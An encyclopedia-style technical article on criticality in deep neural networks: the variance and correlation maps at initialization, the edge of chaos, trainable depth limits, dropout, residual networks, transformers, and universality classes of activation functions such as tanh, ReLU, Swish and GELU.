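# Criticality, the edge of chaos and universality classes of activation functions in deep learning theory

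## Order and chaos in networks with random weights

In deep learning theory, criticality is a property of the random numbers a neural network starts training with. A critical network carries a signal through many layers without it dying out or blowing up. Away from criticality, the signal, or the difference between two signals, changes by a roughly constant factor per layer, and even a modest factor compounds into a huge change over fifty layers. The methods come from statistical physics, and engineers can use the results to choose starting weights for deep networks.

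A fully connected network, the simplest kind, consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a separate number, called a weight, then sums the products and adds another number, called its bias. The total is the neuron's preactivation. The neuron then applies a fixed nonlinear function φ, the activation function, to the preactivation and passes the result to the next layer. Two common choices of φ are tanh, an S-shaped curve that is almost straight near zero and levels off at −1 and 1, and ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The depth L of a network is its number of layers, and the width n is the number of neurons in a layer.

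Gradient descent trains a network by calculating how its error would respond to a slight change in each weight and bias (the gradient), then moving each one a little in the direction that lowers the error. Backpropagation computes the gradient from the output back to the input, multiplying at each layer by that layer's weights and by the slopes of φ. If these factors are typically below one, the gradient vanishes, meaning that it is close to zero by the time it reaches the early layers, which then hardly learn. If the factors are typically above one, the gradient explodes, and the updates become too large to be useful.

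Engineers initialize the weights at random because neurons that start out identical would stay identical during training. The standard initialization draws each weight from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance σ_w²/n, where n is the width of the previous layer, and each bias from a Gaussian with variance σ_b². Dividing by n keeps a sum over n inputs at the same order of magnitude for any layer width. The two parameters σ_w² and σ_b² therefore determine the distribution of all the initial weights and biases.

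In a phase transition, such as water freezing, the behaviour of a large system changes in kind as some setting crosses a threshold. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988), in *Chaos in random neural networks*, found one in recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another over time. With random connections and infinitely many neurons, their model passes from a stationary phase to a chaotic one at a critical value of the gain. The phrase "edge of chaos" comes from work in the same years on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by a fixed local rule. Langton (1990), in *Computation at the edge of chaos*, proposed that such systems transmit, store and modify information best near a phase transition. Norman Packard reported that a genetic algorithm, set to evolve rules for a hard computation, produced rules close to the transition. But Mitchell, Crutchfield and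 Hraber, in *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, ran a similar experiment, got very different results and argued that Packard's interpretation was wrong. Bertschinger, Natschläger and Legenstein (2004) studied random recurrent networks of threshold gates and found that only those near the transition could perform complex computations on time series.

In a feedforward network, signals pass once from input to output, so depth takes the place of time. The claim about the edge of chaos in these networks is more modest than Langton's. It concerns whether signals survive to the output, and it follows from a short calculation.

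### The size of a signal

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, set out that calculation. Take a single input and let K, the signal variance, be the mean square of the preactivations in some layer. A preactivation in the next layer is

z_i = Σ_j W_ij φ(z_j) + b_i.

Hold the lower layer fixed for a moment. Then z_i is a sum of n independent Gaussian terms and a Gaussian bias, so it is Gaussian itself, with mean zero. (For weights from some other distribution, the central limit theorem gives the same answer once n is large.) Products of two different weights average to zero, which leaves a variance of

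σ_w² · (1/n) Σ_j φ(z_j)² + σ_b².

This still depends on the particular values in the lower layer, but only through an average over n neurons. As the layer widens, the average settles on its expected value, and the variance becomes the same in every network drawn from the recipe. That is why width matters to the argument: it removes the randomness from the variance, so that the preactivations are Gaussian with a known spread even when the lower layer is no longer held fixed. Each z_j is then √K times a standard Gaussian variable z, and the variance map follows:

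K_next = σ_w² E[φ(√K z)²] + σ_b².

Physicists call this type of description, which uses averages in place of individual neurons, a mean-field theory. It is exact at infinite width, but in real networks the average over neurons fluctuates a little from layer to layer. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, 2021) writes the same recursion with C_W and C_b for the two variances and calls K the kernel.

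The map is easy to solve for ReLU. A Gaussian preactivation is negative half the time, and ReLU sets those values to zero, so the mean square after φ is exactly K/2. With zero biases, each layer therefore multiplies the signal variance K by σ_w²/2, which preserves K only when σ_w² = 2. At σ_w² = 1.8 the factor is 0.9, and 50 layers reduce K to about 0.5% of its initial value, while at σ_w² = 2.2 the factor is 1.1, and 50 layers multiply K by about 117.

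*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) had already derived that value by the same calculation, without the phase diagram, and a weight variance of 2/n with zero biases is now called He initialization. The previous standard, Xavier initialization, assumes a linear φ and uses 1/n, which halves the signal variance at every layer of a ReLU network. After 30 layers, about a billionth of the variance remains. In the paper's image-recognition experiments, a 30-layer network converged with the new variance but stalled completely with Xavier initialization, with all its gradients close to zero. A 22-layer network trained with either variance, though it began to improve sooner with the new one. In a smaller, 14-layer model, the final accuracies were nearly equal.

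For tanh, the signal cannot grow without bound because the outputs of φ lie between −1 and 1. With any nonzero bias variance, K converges to the map's single stable fixed point, K*, whatever the size of the input. With no biases, every input shrinks towards zero if σ_w² is below 1. If σ_w² is above 1, small signals grow and large ones shrink until both reach a nonzero K*. Even with a stable K, a tanh network is useless if its signal is the same for every input.

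### Two inputs and the edge of chaos

To see whether inputs remain distinguishable, Poole and colleagues sent two of them through the same network and tracked the correlation c of their preactivations. Suppose both signals have already reached size K*. At one neuron the two preactivations are a pair of correlated Gaussians,

u₁ = √K* z₁ and u₂ = √K* (c z₁ + √(1 − c²) z₂),

with z₁ and z₂ independent standard Gaussians. The argument that gave the variance map now gives the correlation map:

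c_next = (σ_w² E[φ(u₁) φ(u₂)] + σ_b²) / K*.

At c = 1 the two preactivations coincide, the numerator reduces to the variance map at its fixed point, and c_next is again 1. Perfect correlation is therefore always a fixed point, as it must be, since identical inputs give identical outputs. What matters is whether the fixed point attracts its neighbours. Differentiating the map with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives its slope there,

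χ_⊥ = σ_w² E[φ′(√K* z)²],

where φ′ is the derivative of φ. Poole and colleagues write this slope as χ₁; the name perpendicular susceptibility comes from *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*. Close to perfect correlation, 1 − c_next ≈ χ_⊥ (1 − c). The squared distance between two signals of equal size is proportional to 1 − c, so χ_⊥ is also the factor by which one layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs. The formula can be read directly in those terms: φ scales a small difference at each neuron by the local slope φ′, and the random weights then scale its mean square by σ_w².

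In the ordered phase, where χ_⊥ < 1, any two inputs grow more alike with every layer and end up perfectly correlated. In the chaotic phase, where χ_⊥ > 1, nearby inputs separate until their correlation reaches a second, stable fixed point c* < 1, so inputs that began nearly identical end up as far apart as inputs that had little in common. At the edge of chaos, where χ_⊥ = 1, a small distance between inputs neither grows nor shrinks to first order.

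Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) calculated in *Deep Information Propagation* that, in a network of constant width, the mean squared gradient also changes by a factor χ_⊥ per layer on its way back from the output, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. Caesar (2026) explains in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* that the factor is the same in both directions because backpropagation uses the same slopes φ′ and the transposes of the same weight matrices, and a matrix and its transpose stretch random vectors by the same factors.

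The tanh phase diagram has σ_w² on one axis and σ_b² on the other. Its critical line has a closed form, which Caesar states by running through the possible values of K*: for each one,

σ_w² = 1 / E[φ′(√K* z)²] and σ_b² = K* − E[φ(√K* z)²] / E[φ′(√K* z)²].

The critical line starts at σ_w² = 1, σ_b² = 0, where K* is zero and tanh is effectively linear. Both variances increase along the line; at a bias variance of 0.09, for instance, the critical weight variance is about 1.95. Raising the weight variance at fixed bias variance moves a network from order into chaos, while raising the bias variance at fixed weight variance returns it to order. The bias has this effect partly because both inputs receive the same biases, which makes them more alike, and partly because larger preactivations push tanh into its flat regions, where φ′ is small.

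ReLU has no such line. Its slope is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so χ_⊥ = σ_w²/2, which is also the factor that multiplies the signal variance. The edge is therefore at σ_w² = 2, the same value as He initialization. *Dropout Universality* (Fernandez Sarmiento, 2026) describes this coincidence as peculiar to ReLU. Adding biases at σ_w² = 2 makes K grow by σ_b² at every layer without limit, so the edge shrinks to the single point σ_w² = 2, σ_b² = 0. Chaos also means less for ReLU than for tanh. In a ReLU network without biases, larger weights multiply all signals by a common factor without changing the correlation between any two of them, so the distances between signals grow only because the signals themselves do. A fuller definition of criticality has to include signal size as well as distance, and for most activation functions those are two separate conditions.

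In 2016, Poole and colleagues checked both maps against simulated tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer. Single random networks followed the theoretical curves closely, even though the theory is exact only at infinite width. The signal size often settled within 4 layers, whereas correlations took about 20 because their map lies closer to the diagonal c_next = c, so each layer moves them less towards the fixed point. A network of moderate depth may therefore end before its correlations have settled. The word "transient" in the paper's title refers to chaos that ends at the last layer.

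### Expressive power at the start of training

Poole and colleagues were less concerned with training than with expressive power, the range and complexity of the functions a network can compute. Their test object was a circle of inputs, which each layer turns into a new closed curve in the space of its preactivations. Stretching a circle evenly makes it longer and flatter in equal measure, so the total angle through which its direction turns remains 2π. A chaotic tanh network has a different effect. Every layer multiplies the squared length of each small piece of the curve by χ_⊥, and the squared curvature κ², scaled to remove its dependence on width, obeys

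κ²_next = 3χ₂/χ_⊥² + κ²/χ_⊥, with χ₂ = σ_w² E[φ″(√K* z)²].

The first term is the new bending that the activation function's curvature φ″ adds at every layer, and the second is the flattening that comes with stretching. For χ_⊥ above 1, the two balance and κ settles at a constant, while the length keeps growing as χ_⊥ raised to half the number of layers. At χ_⊥ = 1.5, twenty layers lengthen the curve about 58 times. The total turning of the curve, which the paper calls global curvature, therefore grows exponentially with depth. Simulations agreed with these equations. Other experiments in the paper examined the boundary that a linear classifier on the last layer draws in input space. Some of the boundary's principal curvatures also grew exponentially with depth, but this result is only numerical and has not been derived in the paper.

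For comparison, the paper proves a bound for shallow networks, which have one hidden layer. Suppose φ never decreases and its outputs span a bounded range R, and suppose the input curve reverses direction at most s times along any axis. Then, whatever the weights, the curve's image in a hidden layer of n neurons has length at most n(1 + s)R. This is because each neuron's output moves in only one direction between reversals and so travels at most R each time, and the bound sums these distances over all neurons. The paper normalizes length by dividing it by √n, so the normalized bound grows as √n. A shallow network would therefore need exponentially many neurons to match the length that a chaotic network reaches through depth.

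The abstract makes the broader claim that no shallow network can efficiently compute these deep random functions. The theorem bounds a length inside the hidden layer, but not how well a weighted sum of the hidden neurons might approximate a given output. It also excludes ReLU, whose outputs have no upper limit. The paper gives the broader claim some support with an experiment in which the hidden weights were left random and only a linear readout was fitted. Deep networks reproduced rapidly varying target functions that networks with one hidden layer could not, even at a width of 10,000. Unless otherwise specified, the paper's simulations use σ_w = 4 and σ_b = 0.3. At that bias variance the edge of chaos lies near σ_w² = 1.95, so these networks, with σ_w² = 16, are far into the chaotic phase.

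The chaotic phase is a poor starting point for training. The factor χ_⊥ that lengthens the curve in the forward pass also multiplies the squared gradient at each layer in the backward pass. At χ_⊥ = 1.5, a gradient 20 layers below the output is about 58 times as large as at the output, and the ratio grows exponentially with distance from the output. Poole and colleagues point out that in the chaotic phase a small change to the weights of an early layer can greatly alter the function the network computes. They count this as another sign of expressive power, but it hinders gradient descent, which relies on small steps having predictable effects. Two nearly identical images also reach the last layer as almost unrelated signals, so fitting the label of one does little to help the network classify the other.

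He initialization, which engineers use for ReLU networks, does not produce this complexity. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021) proved in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length* that under He initialization the expected length of an output curve shrinks slightly with depth, faster in narrow networks than in wide ones. They traced the earlier belief in exponential growth for ReLU networks to unrealistically large weights and to a factor of 2 missing from a published bound. Their result is compatible with the tanh result, since exponential growth requires χ_⊥ above 1 and He initialization gives χ_⊥ = 1. But it weakens the idea that deep networks work well because they start out complicated. Hanin and colleagues suggest instead that training starts from a simple function and tends to find solutions not far from it, which may help explain why trained networks generalize.

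A network in the ordered phase gives almost the same output for every input, and its gradients vanish. Schoenholz and colleagues proposed that a network can be trained only if information about its input gets through all of its layers. If so, the farther a network is from the edge of chaos, the fewer layers it can have and still be trained.

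## How the edge of chaos limits trainable depth

Once two signals have reached the fixed points of the variance and correlation maps, the network has lost the information that distinguished this pair from any other. Schoenholz and colleagues calculated how many layers that takes by linearizing each map, which means approximating it near its fixed point with a straight line. Under this approximation, every layer multiplies the remaining deviation by the same number, so the deviation decays exponentially over a characteristic depth.

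### Two depth scales

Suppose that in some layer the signal variance is K* + ε, with ε small. Differentiating the variance map with respect to K gives

ε_next = χ_∥ ε, with χ_∥ = χ_⊥ + σ_w² E[φ(√K* z) φ″(√K* z)].

The factor χ_∥ is the parallel susceptibility. After ℓ layers the deviation has shrunk to χ_∥^ℓ of its first value, which equals e^(−ℓ/ξ_q) with

ξ_q = −1/ln χ_∥.

For tanh, φ″ always has the opposite sign to φ, so the second term is negative and χ_∥ is smaller than χ_⊥. Even on the edge, at σ_w² = 2.00 and σ_b² = 0.104, χ_∥ is about 0.44 and ξ_q (q is the paper's symbol for K) is about 1.2 layers, so signals settle to their final size within a few layers. The exception is the start of the critical line, where K* is zero and both susceptibilities equal 1.

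For the correlation map, let c = c* + ε. Then

ε_next = σ_w² E[φ′(u₁) φ′(u₂)] ε,

where u₁ and u₂ are the preactivations of the two inputs at correlation c*. The correlation depth ξ_c is −1 divided by the logarithm of that factor. In the ordered phase c* = 1, so u₁ and u₂ coincide, the factor becomes χ_⊥, and

ξ_c = −1/ln χ_⊥.

The correlation depth ξ_c is about 9.5 layers at χ_⊥ = 0.9 and about 100 at χ_⊥ = 0.99, and it grows without limit as χ_⊥ approaches 1. In the chaotic phase, ξ_c depends instead on the slope at the second fixed point, c* < 1. This slope is below 1 because the fixed point is stable, but it rises to 1 as the network nears the edge of chaos, so ξ_c diverges from both sides.

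At the edge of chaos, correlations converge as a power law in depth instead of exponentially. For tanh with nonzero biases, the correlation c still approaches 1, but 1 − c falls only in proportion to 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the depth.

### Gradients and the training experiments

The rule that gradients also change by a factor of χ_⊥ per layer requires a further assumption, that the backward weights are independent of the forward weights. Schoenholz and colleagues treated the backward weights as a fresh random draw, but backpropagation reuses the forward weights, so the gradient reaching a layer is not independent of the signal there. If neighbouring layers differ in width, the gradient is also multiplied by the ratio of their widths. Yang and Schoenholz (2017) made the same independence assumption in *Mean Field Residual Networks* and listed explaining why it gives accurate predictions as an open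 problem.

Schoenholz and colleagues built random networks of 240 layers with 300 neurons each and computed gradients on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For σ_w² between 1 and 4, the squared gradient grew or shrank exponentially over many orders of magnitude, at close to the predicted rates. They attributed the deviations near the edge of chaos mainly to the networks' finite width.

In the chaotic phase, gradients grow during backpropagation over a depth scale of |1/ln χ_⊥| layers, while the covariance between the gradients of two different inputs decays over a different scale, ξ_c layers. A deep chaotic network can therefore produce very large gradients that have little in common from one input to the next, which makes them less useful for training.

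In its precise form, the trainability hypothesis is that a trainable network should not be much deeper than the correlation depth ξ_c. To test this, Schoenholz and colleagues trained tanh networks with 10 to 300 layers, σ_w² from 1 to 4 and σ_b² = 0.05, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, and RMSProp, which also adapts the step size of each weight. Training runs lasted between 200 and 14,000 steps.

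Networks could be trained up to a depth of about 6ξ_c, with no obvious dependence on the dataset, the training time or the algorithm. At that depth in the ordered phase, the squared distance between two nearby signals has shrunk by a factor of e⁶, about 400. Under the 6ξ_c limit, a 100-layer network in the ordered phase needs χ_⊥ of at least 0.94, and a 300-layer network at least 0.98. Schoenholz and colleagues did not explain the factor of six, which is an empirical cutoff for the training budgets and learning rates they tried.

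The experiments measured accuracy on the training images after a fixed number of steps, which shows whether and how fast a network fits its data but is a poor guide to its accuracy on new images. The networks eventually fitted their training images perfectly, and test accuracy was 98% on MNIST and 55% on CIFAR-10.

### How dropout removes the critical point

Dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting, keeps each neuron's output with probability ρ during training and otherwise sets it to zero, with a new random choice each time. It divides the surviving outputs by ρ to preserve the mean output. (Schoenholz and colleagues call ρ the "dropout rate", although it is the probability of keeping a unit.) For a single input, this only raises the effective weight variance from σ_w² to σ_w²/ρ.

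For two inputs the effect is more drastic, because each input gets its own random mask. Even if two signals are identical at some layer, different neurons drop out for each, and in the next layer their correlation is

c_next = 1 − h, with h = ((1 − ρ)/(ρ K*)) σ_w² E[φ(√K* z)²].

Since h is positive for any ρ below 1, perfect correlation is no longer a fixed point. The sharp transition disappears, and ξ_c stays finite for every weight variance. In experiments with ρ = 0.99, 0.98 and 0.94, even the weakest dropout (ρ = 0.99, which removes 1% of outputs) limited trainable depth to about 100 layers.

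These dropout runs also test whether gradient size or the correlation between inputs limits trainable depth, two explanations that make the same prediction in the ordered phase without dropout. Near the original edge of chaos, gradients keep a stable size under dropout, but correlations do not stay stable. If gradient size alone determined whether a network trains, very deep networks should still have trained there. Instead, the boundary between trainable and untrainable networks followed ξ_c, which is the paper's best evidence that correlation between inputs matters independently of gradient size.

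Fernandez Sarmiento worked out in 2026 how ξ_c depends on the strength of dropout. Let m = 1 − c. For a smooth φ at χ_⊥ = 1, the map near perfect correlation is

m_next ≈ h + m − (g/2) m², with g = σ_w² K* E[φ″(√K* z)²].

Setting m_next = m gives the new fixed point, m = √(2h/g). The slope of the map there is 1 − √(2gh), so ξ_c ≈ 1/√(2gh). For tanh at σ_b² = 0.05 and ρ = 0.99, this leading-order formula gives about 13 layers. Six times that is about 80 layers, not far from the limit of 100 in the earlier experiments.

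A kinked function such as ReLU has m^(3/2) in place of m², because the kink matters only for neurons whose two preactivations fall on opposite sides of it. The correlation depth then scales as h^(−1/3) rather than h^(−1/2), so doubling the correlation depth requires cutting dropout eightfold, compared with fourfold for a smooth function.

Both laws imply that, for a fixed total amount of dropout, signals travel farther if the dropout is concentrated in a few layers. The propagation formula does not depend on which layers these are. Fernandez Sarmiento chose the earliest ones for a separate reason, that a disturbance near the input affects more of the network. On the CIFAR image sets, front-loading the dropout cut the final test loss by 18–35% in fully connected networks and by 4–7% in vision transformers. At each run's best epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the reduction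 was only 1.4–2.5%. Most of the benefit therefore came from reducing overfitting late in training, which a theory of initial weights does not describe.

### Testing the trainability claim

The 2017 paper's hypothesis is that a network can be trained only if signals can pass through it. Its abstract makes the stronger claim that random networks train "precisely when information can travel through them", which would make this condition sufficient as well as necessary.

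Bukva, de Gier and colleagues (2023), in *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks*, tested the strong version by moving along the edge instead of across it. Along the edge, χ_⊥ stays at 1 while K* increases, so more neurons sit in the flat regions of tanh. They calculated that tanh outputs spread most evenly between −1 and 1 when K* = π²/12, about 0.82, which happens on the edge at σ_w² = 2.00. In 100-layer networks trained on MNIST at a typical learning rate of about 0.001, accuracy held steady until σ_w² reached about 2.5, then fell sharply. Smaller learning rates moved the drop to larger weight variances, sometimes by up to a factor of ten. On CIFAR-10 the decline was more gradual.

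Being at the edge of chaos is not sufficient for the best training, but Bukva and colleagues concluded that it is still necessary. They reproduced the original pattern in networks of 300 layers, where accuracy was poor everywhere away from the edge. This requirement applies to deep, plain networks. In shallow ones, the exponential decay acts over too few layers to do harm, and saturation matters more than distance from the edge.

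Philipp (2021), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, rejected the framework more broadly, arguing that "signal propagation" was never well defined and that chaos can be good and the edge of chaos bad. Philipp instead proposed the nonlinearity coefficient, a single number that measures how nonlinear a network is before training and can be computed for any feedforward network with one input and one output. In a large study of fully connected and convolutional networks, the coefficient strongly predicted test error. Philipp concluded that excessive complexity at initialization harms generalization but not trainability, which contradicts the usual account of the chaotic phase. Differences in tuning may explain part of the disagreement, since Philipp recommends an exhaustive search over learning rates, whereas Schoenholz and colleagues searched in steps of a factor of ten.

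The complaint about definitions is partly justified. In *Revisiting Deep Information Propagation*, D'Inverno, Hu and colleagues (2025) count information as transmitted if two signals are still a minimum distance apart at the last layer. By that test, a chaotic network transmits information at any depth, whereas Schoenholz and colleagues consider the information lost because every pair of signals ends up at the same correlation c*. But ξ_c has an exact definition, and the 6ξ_c rule can be checked without agreeing on what "information" means.

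D'Inverno and colleagues treat the chaotic phase as undesirable because it amplifies noise. They compared pairs of independent inputs with pairs that differed by one part in 100,000. At 10 layers, the close pairs stayed close and the independent pairs stayed apart, but at 1,000 layers both kinds of pair ended up the same distance apart. They therefore recommend starting near the edge of chaos and keeping the depth moderate.

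They also mapped the boundary between phases in networks with 1,000 layers and only 100 neurons per layer. They found a fractal rather than the smooth curve that infinite-width theory predicts. It had detail at every scale they examined and an estimated dimension of about 1.85, compared with 1 for a smooth curve. These networks are ten times as deep as they are wide, which is far from the conditions the theory assumes, and the study did not train them. Caesar has calculated that finite width also shifts the edge.

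*Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) proposes that the boundary for training is the line along which a network responds most strongly to a change in its weights, rather than the edge of chaos. The two lines meet only at σ_w² = 1, σ_b² = 0 and separate when the network has biases. In the paper's experiments, networks became trainable at the line of strongest response.

Evidence from trained networks is harder to interpret. In *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, Vock and Meisel (2025) examined 80 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a benchmark of over a million photographs. For each network, they estimated how fast a small input change grows per layer in the direction where it grows fastest. All the networks were on the chaotic side by this measure, and those closer to zero growth tended to be more accurate. Measures of criticality alone explained 32–50% of the variation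 in accuracy, compared with 7–20% for measures of size alone.

To test for more than a correlation, Vock and Meisel also added a penalty for nonzero growth to the training objective. Accuracy on MNIST rose under all four initializations they tried. In networks trained on a long series of tasks, the penalty also prevented the usual decline in the ability to learn.

However, these results concern a different kind of criticality. The susceptibility χ_⊥ is the mean squared stretching over all directions before training, while Vock and Meisel tracked the largest stretching after training. The largest stretching is never below the root mean square, so perturbations can shrink on average even if they keep their size in the most sensitive direction. Their MNIST network also had only two hidden layers, too few for a depth limit to matter. The study supports controlling sensitivity during training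 but does not test the 6ξ_c rule.

Training can also move a network away from its initial state. In a 12-layer ReLU network with very weak dropout, Fernandez Sarmiento found that the mean correlation between different CIFAR-10 images at the last layer fell from 0.90 to 0.76 over 35 epochs, further from the 0.98 that the initialization theory predicts at infinite depth.

Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) come closest to deriving the link between correlations and learning, in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*. They study a class of bounded, smooth activation functions that includes tanh, and take the width to infinity before the depth. In practice, they find, correlations remain informative at infinite depth only at a single point of the phase diagram, which for tanh is σ_w² = 1, σ_b² = 0. At that point K decays towards zero, so tanh becomes increasingly linear, and the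 drift towards perfect correlation fades before it erases the differences between inputs. Elsewhere on the edge the correlation depth is infinite, but correlations still eventually converge to 1, following a slow power law.

Combette and colleagues proved that, at that point, the neural tangent kernel becomes exactly proportional to the correlation between the outputs as depth goes to infinity. This kernel describes how a training step on one input changes the output for another. In a very wide network, it stays fixed during training and determines how quickly the network learns different patterns. The surviving correlations therefore determine how the network learns, as Schoenholz and colleagues had conjectured. The proof does not cover networks whose kernel changes during training.

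Some researchers have sought a stronger property than criticality, dynamical isometry, in which the whole network stretches small input changes by a factor near 1 in every direction. Combette and colleagues show that at the critical point this factor still decays as a power of depth. Orthogonal initialization, which draws each weight matrix as a scaled random rotation, makes the factor vary less between directions but does not stop the decay.

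### Skip connections, normalization and transformers

Most modern deep networks avoid the exponential laws through their architecture. In a residual network, skip connections add each block's input to its output, so the block computes only a correction. Yang and Schoenholz derived the corresponding maps for fully connected residual networks. With tanh, each block adds a bounded amount to the signal variance, so the variance grows in proportion to depth. Correlations approach their fixed point as a power of depth, with an exponent between about 0.36 and 0.5. At an exponent of 0.5, reducing the deviation from the fixed point tenfold takes a hundred times as many layers.

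On the way back, each block multiplies the mean squared gradient by

1 + σ_v² σ_w² E[φ′(√K z)²],

where σ_v² is the variance of a second set of weights at the block's output. The 1 comes from the skip connection and means that gradients cannot vanish. They do still grow. As K increases in proportion to the layer number ℓ, the share of neurons in the steep part of tanh falls as 1/√ℓ. Adding up these contributions over L layers gives total growth of e^(A√L) for some constant A, much slower than the exponential growth in a plain chaotic network.

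Since A is proportional to σ_w, σ_w² must fall as 1/L to keep the total growth fixed. In MNIST experiments, the largest weight variance that still gave the best test accuracy followed this rule. Initialization schemes that don't depend on depth, such as Xavier and He, therefore cannot be optimal for these residual networks at every depth.

ReLU residual networks behaved differently. Their signals grow exponentially, and in one simulation they became too large for the computer to represent after about 100 layers. But the best test accuracy came from settings just short of that failure, where the gradients with respect to the signals exploded most, so exploding gradients are not always a sign of a bad initialization. Yang and Schoenholz explain this by the gradients with respect to the weights, each of which is the product of a forward signal and a backward gradient. The signal grows toward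 the output and the gradient grows toward the input, so their product has about the same size in every layer. How far apart the network moved two inputs predicted its accuracy.

Their networks had no normalization layers, which control signal size directly. Layer normalization, for example, rescales the values in a layer to a fixed mean and variance for each input. In a plain network, this fixes K, but the slope of the correlation map still compounds from layer to layer. Layer normalization has a stronger effect when combined with skip connections. If each block normalizes its input before computing the correction, every correction has about the same size, and the total variance grows in proportion to ℓ. The correction in block ℓ is then only about 1/ℓ of the total, and the gradient changes by a factor of roughly 1 + a/ℓ, where a is a constant. Over L blocks, these factors multiply to a power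 of L, even for ReLU.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use both devices but can also lose information in another way. A transformer represents a text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), each with its own vector. Its self-attention layers replace each vector with a weighted average of all of them. If the weights are nearly equal, the vectors within a single text become more and more alike, much as those of different inputs do in the ordered phase. This process ends in rank collapse, which makes gradients vanish.

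*Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) identifies the opposite failure as entropy collapse, in which each token attends to only a few others, determined by the random weights, and training becomes unstable. The paper uses a theory of signals at initialization to compute a diagram for a 60-layer version of BERT, a language model, with a trainable region between the two failures. Models initialized in either failing region did not train, as the theory predicted. Keeping the tokens distinct required sufficiently strong skip connections around the attention layers.

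Transformers also have an analogue of the edge of chaos. *Homogenized Transformers* (2026) describes earlier work that found one transition for the similarity of tokens in the forward pass and another for the size of gradients in the backward pass. That work recommended initializing transformers where the two transitions meet. The two conditions have to be tuned together in a transformer, whereas χ_⊥ = 1 satisfies both in a plain tanh network.

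## Sorting activation functions into universality classes

The edge of chaos is a line for tanh and a single point for ReLU, and so far each activation function has needed its own calculation. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin instead sort activation functions into a few groups, using an idea from physics. Near a phase transition, physical quantities often follow power laws, and very different systems can share the same exponents. A standard example is a fluid near its critical point and certain magnets about to lose their magnetism. Physicists say such systems belong to the same universality class.

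The renormalization group, which Kenneth Wilson put into its modern form in 1971, explains how different physical systems can end up with the same description. Physicists average over a system's finest details, describe what remains with a few parameters, and repeat the process at larger and larger scales. The parameters change at every step, and they can approach the same values even when the systems began differently.

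Roberts, Yaida and Hanin do something similar with depth. They start from the joint distribution of all the preactivations in a network and average over the first layer, then the second, until only the output layer remains. They call the resulting change in the distribution "representation group flow". The analogy holds in two important ways: averaging discards information, so the flow cannot be reversed, and most details of φ stop mattering after many layers.

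The analogy is looser in other ways. Renormalization describes one system at larger and larger distances, whereas each layer of a network computes new quantities, and distance is not defined within a fully connected layer. Real networks may also have too few layers to get close to the limit. The book's calculation concerns networks with random weights, which have not yet learned a hierarchy of features, though the book compares the flow to the way a trained image classifier is supposed to work, with edges in the early layers and whole objects in the later ones.

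### The second condition for criticality

The book's definition of criticality is stricter than the edge of chaos. Both susceptibilities must equal 1 at the fixed point:

χ_⊥ = 1 and χ_∥ = 1.

The names refer to directions in the space of inputs. A small change parallel to an input alters its length, while a perpendicular change alters its direction. On the edge of chaos, a network preserves small differences in direction to first order but may still lose differences in length, as tanh networks with nonzero biases do within a few layers.

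Since χ_∥ equals χ_⊥ plus σ_w² E[φ(√K* z) φ″(√K* z)], both can equal 1 only if

E[φ(√K* z) φ″(√K* z)] = 0.

For tanh, only the endpoint of the critical line is critical in the book's sense. At that point, σ_w² = 1, σ_b² = 0 and K* = 0.

To find the critical settings of any other function, choose a trial value of K and calculate σ_w² and σ_b² from the formulas for the tanh critical line, with the new φ in place of tanh. This makes K a fixed point with χ_⊥ = 1. Then vary K until χ_∥ is also 1, and check that the bias variance is not negative. The search gives these results:

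| Class | Function | K* | Critical σ_w² | Critical σ_b² | K at large depth ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-invariant | Linear | any | 1 | 0 | constant |
| Scale-invariant | ReLU | any | 2 | 0 | constant |
| K* = 0 | tanh | 0 | 1 | 0 | about 1/(2ℓ) |
| K* = 0 | sin | 0 | 1 | 0 | about 1/ℓ |
| Half-stable | Swish | 14.3 | 1.988 | 0.555 | approaches K* only from below |
| Half-stable | GELU | 3.56 | 1.983 | 0.173 | approaches K* only from above |
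| None | Sigmoid | – | – | would be −4 | – |
| None | Softplus | – | – | – | – |

### The classes one by one

A scale-invariant function consists of two straight lines that meet at zero, with slope a₊ for positive inputs and a₋ for negative ones. Its only curvature is at the kink, where φ is zero, so every value of K passes the test. At the critical weight variance, 2/(a₊² + a₋²), K stays at the value set by the input. For ReLU, this variance is He initialization.

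Smooth functions introduce a scale, because they look straight only when the signal is small enough. For a fixed point at K* = 0, φ(0) must be zero, and φ′(0) must be nonzero or no finite weight variance would preserve small signals. Write φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ for the first three derivatives of φ at zero. With σ_w² = 1/φ₁² and no biases, the variance map for small K is

K_next ≈ K + a₁K², with a₁ = φ₃/φ₁ + (3/4)(φ₂/φ₁)².

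If a₁ is negative, 1/K increases by about −a₁ at each layer, so K approaches 1/(−a₁ℓ). For tanh, a₁ = −2 and K is about 0.005 at layer 100. For sin, a₁ = −1 and K is about twice as large. K decays with the same exponent for both functions but with different constants, as physicists expect within a universality class. A designer could also balance the derivatives so that a₁ = 0. K would then fall as 1/√ℓ, provided the coefficient of K³ were negative.

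Swish, defined as z/(1 + e^(−z)), and GELU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, are smooth relatives of ReLU. Both have a positive a₁, so signals move away from K = 0. Both curve upwards near zero and downwards farther out, and the two contributions to E[φφ″] cancel at one nonzero K*. This fixed point is half-stable, meaning that it attracts signals on one side (below for Swish, above for GELU) and repels them on the other. Close to the fixed point, a deviation δ changes by only about 0.000003δ² per layer for Swish and 0.00014δ² for GELU, so in practice both behave almost like ReLU there.

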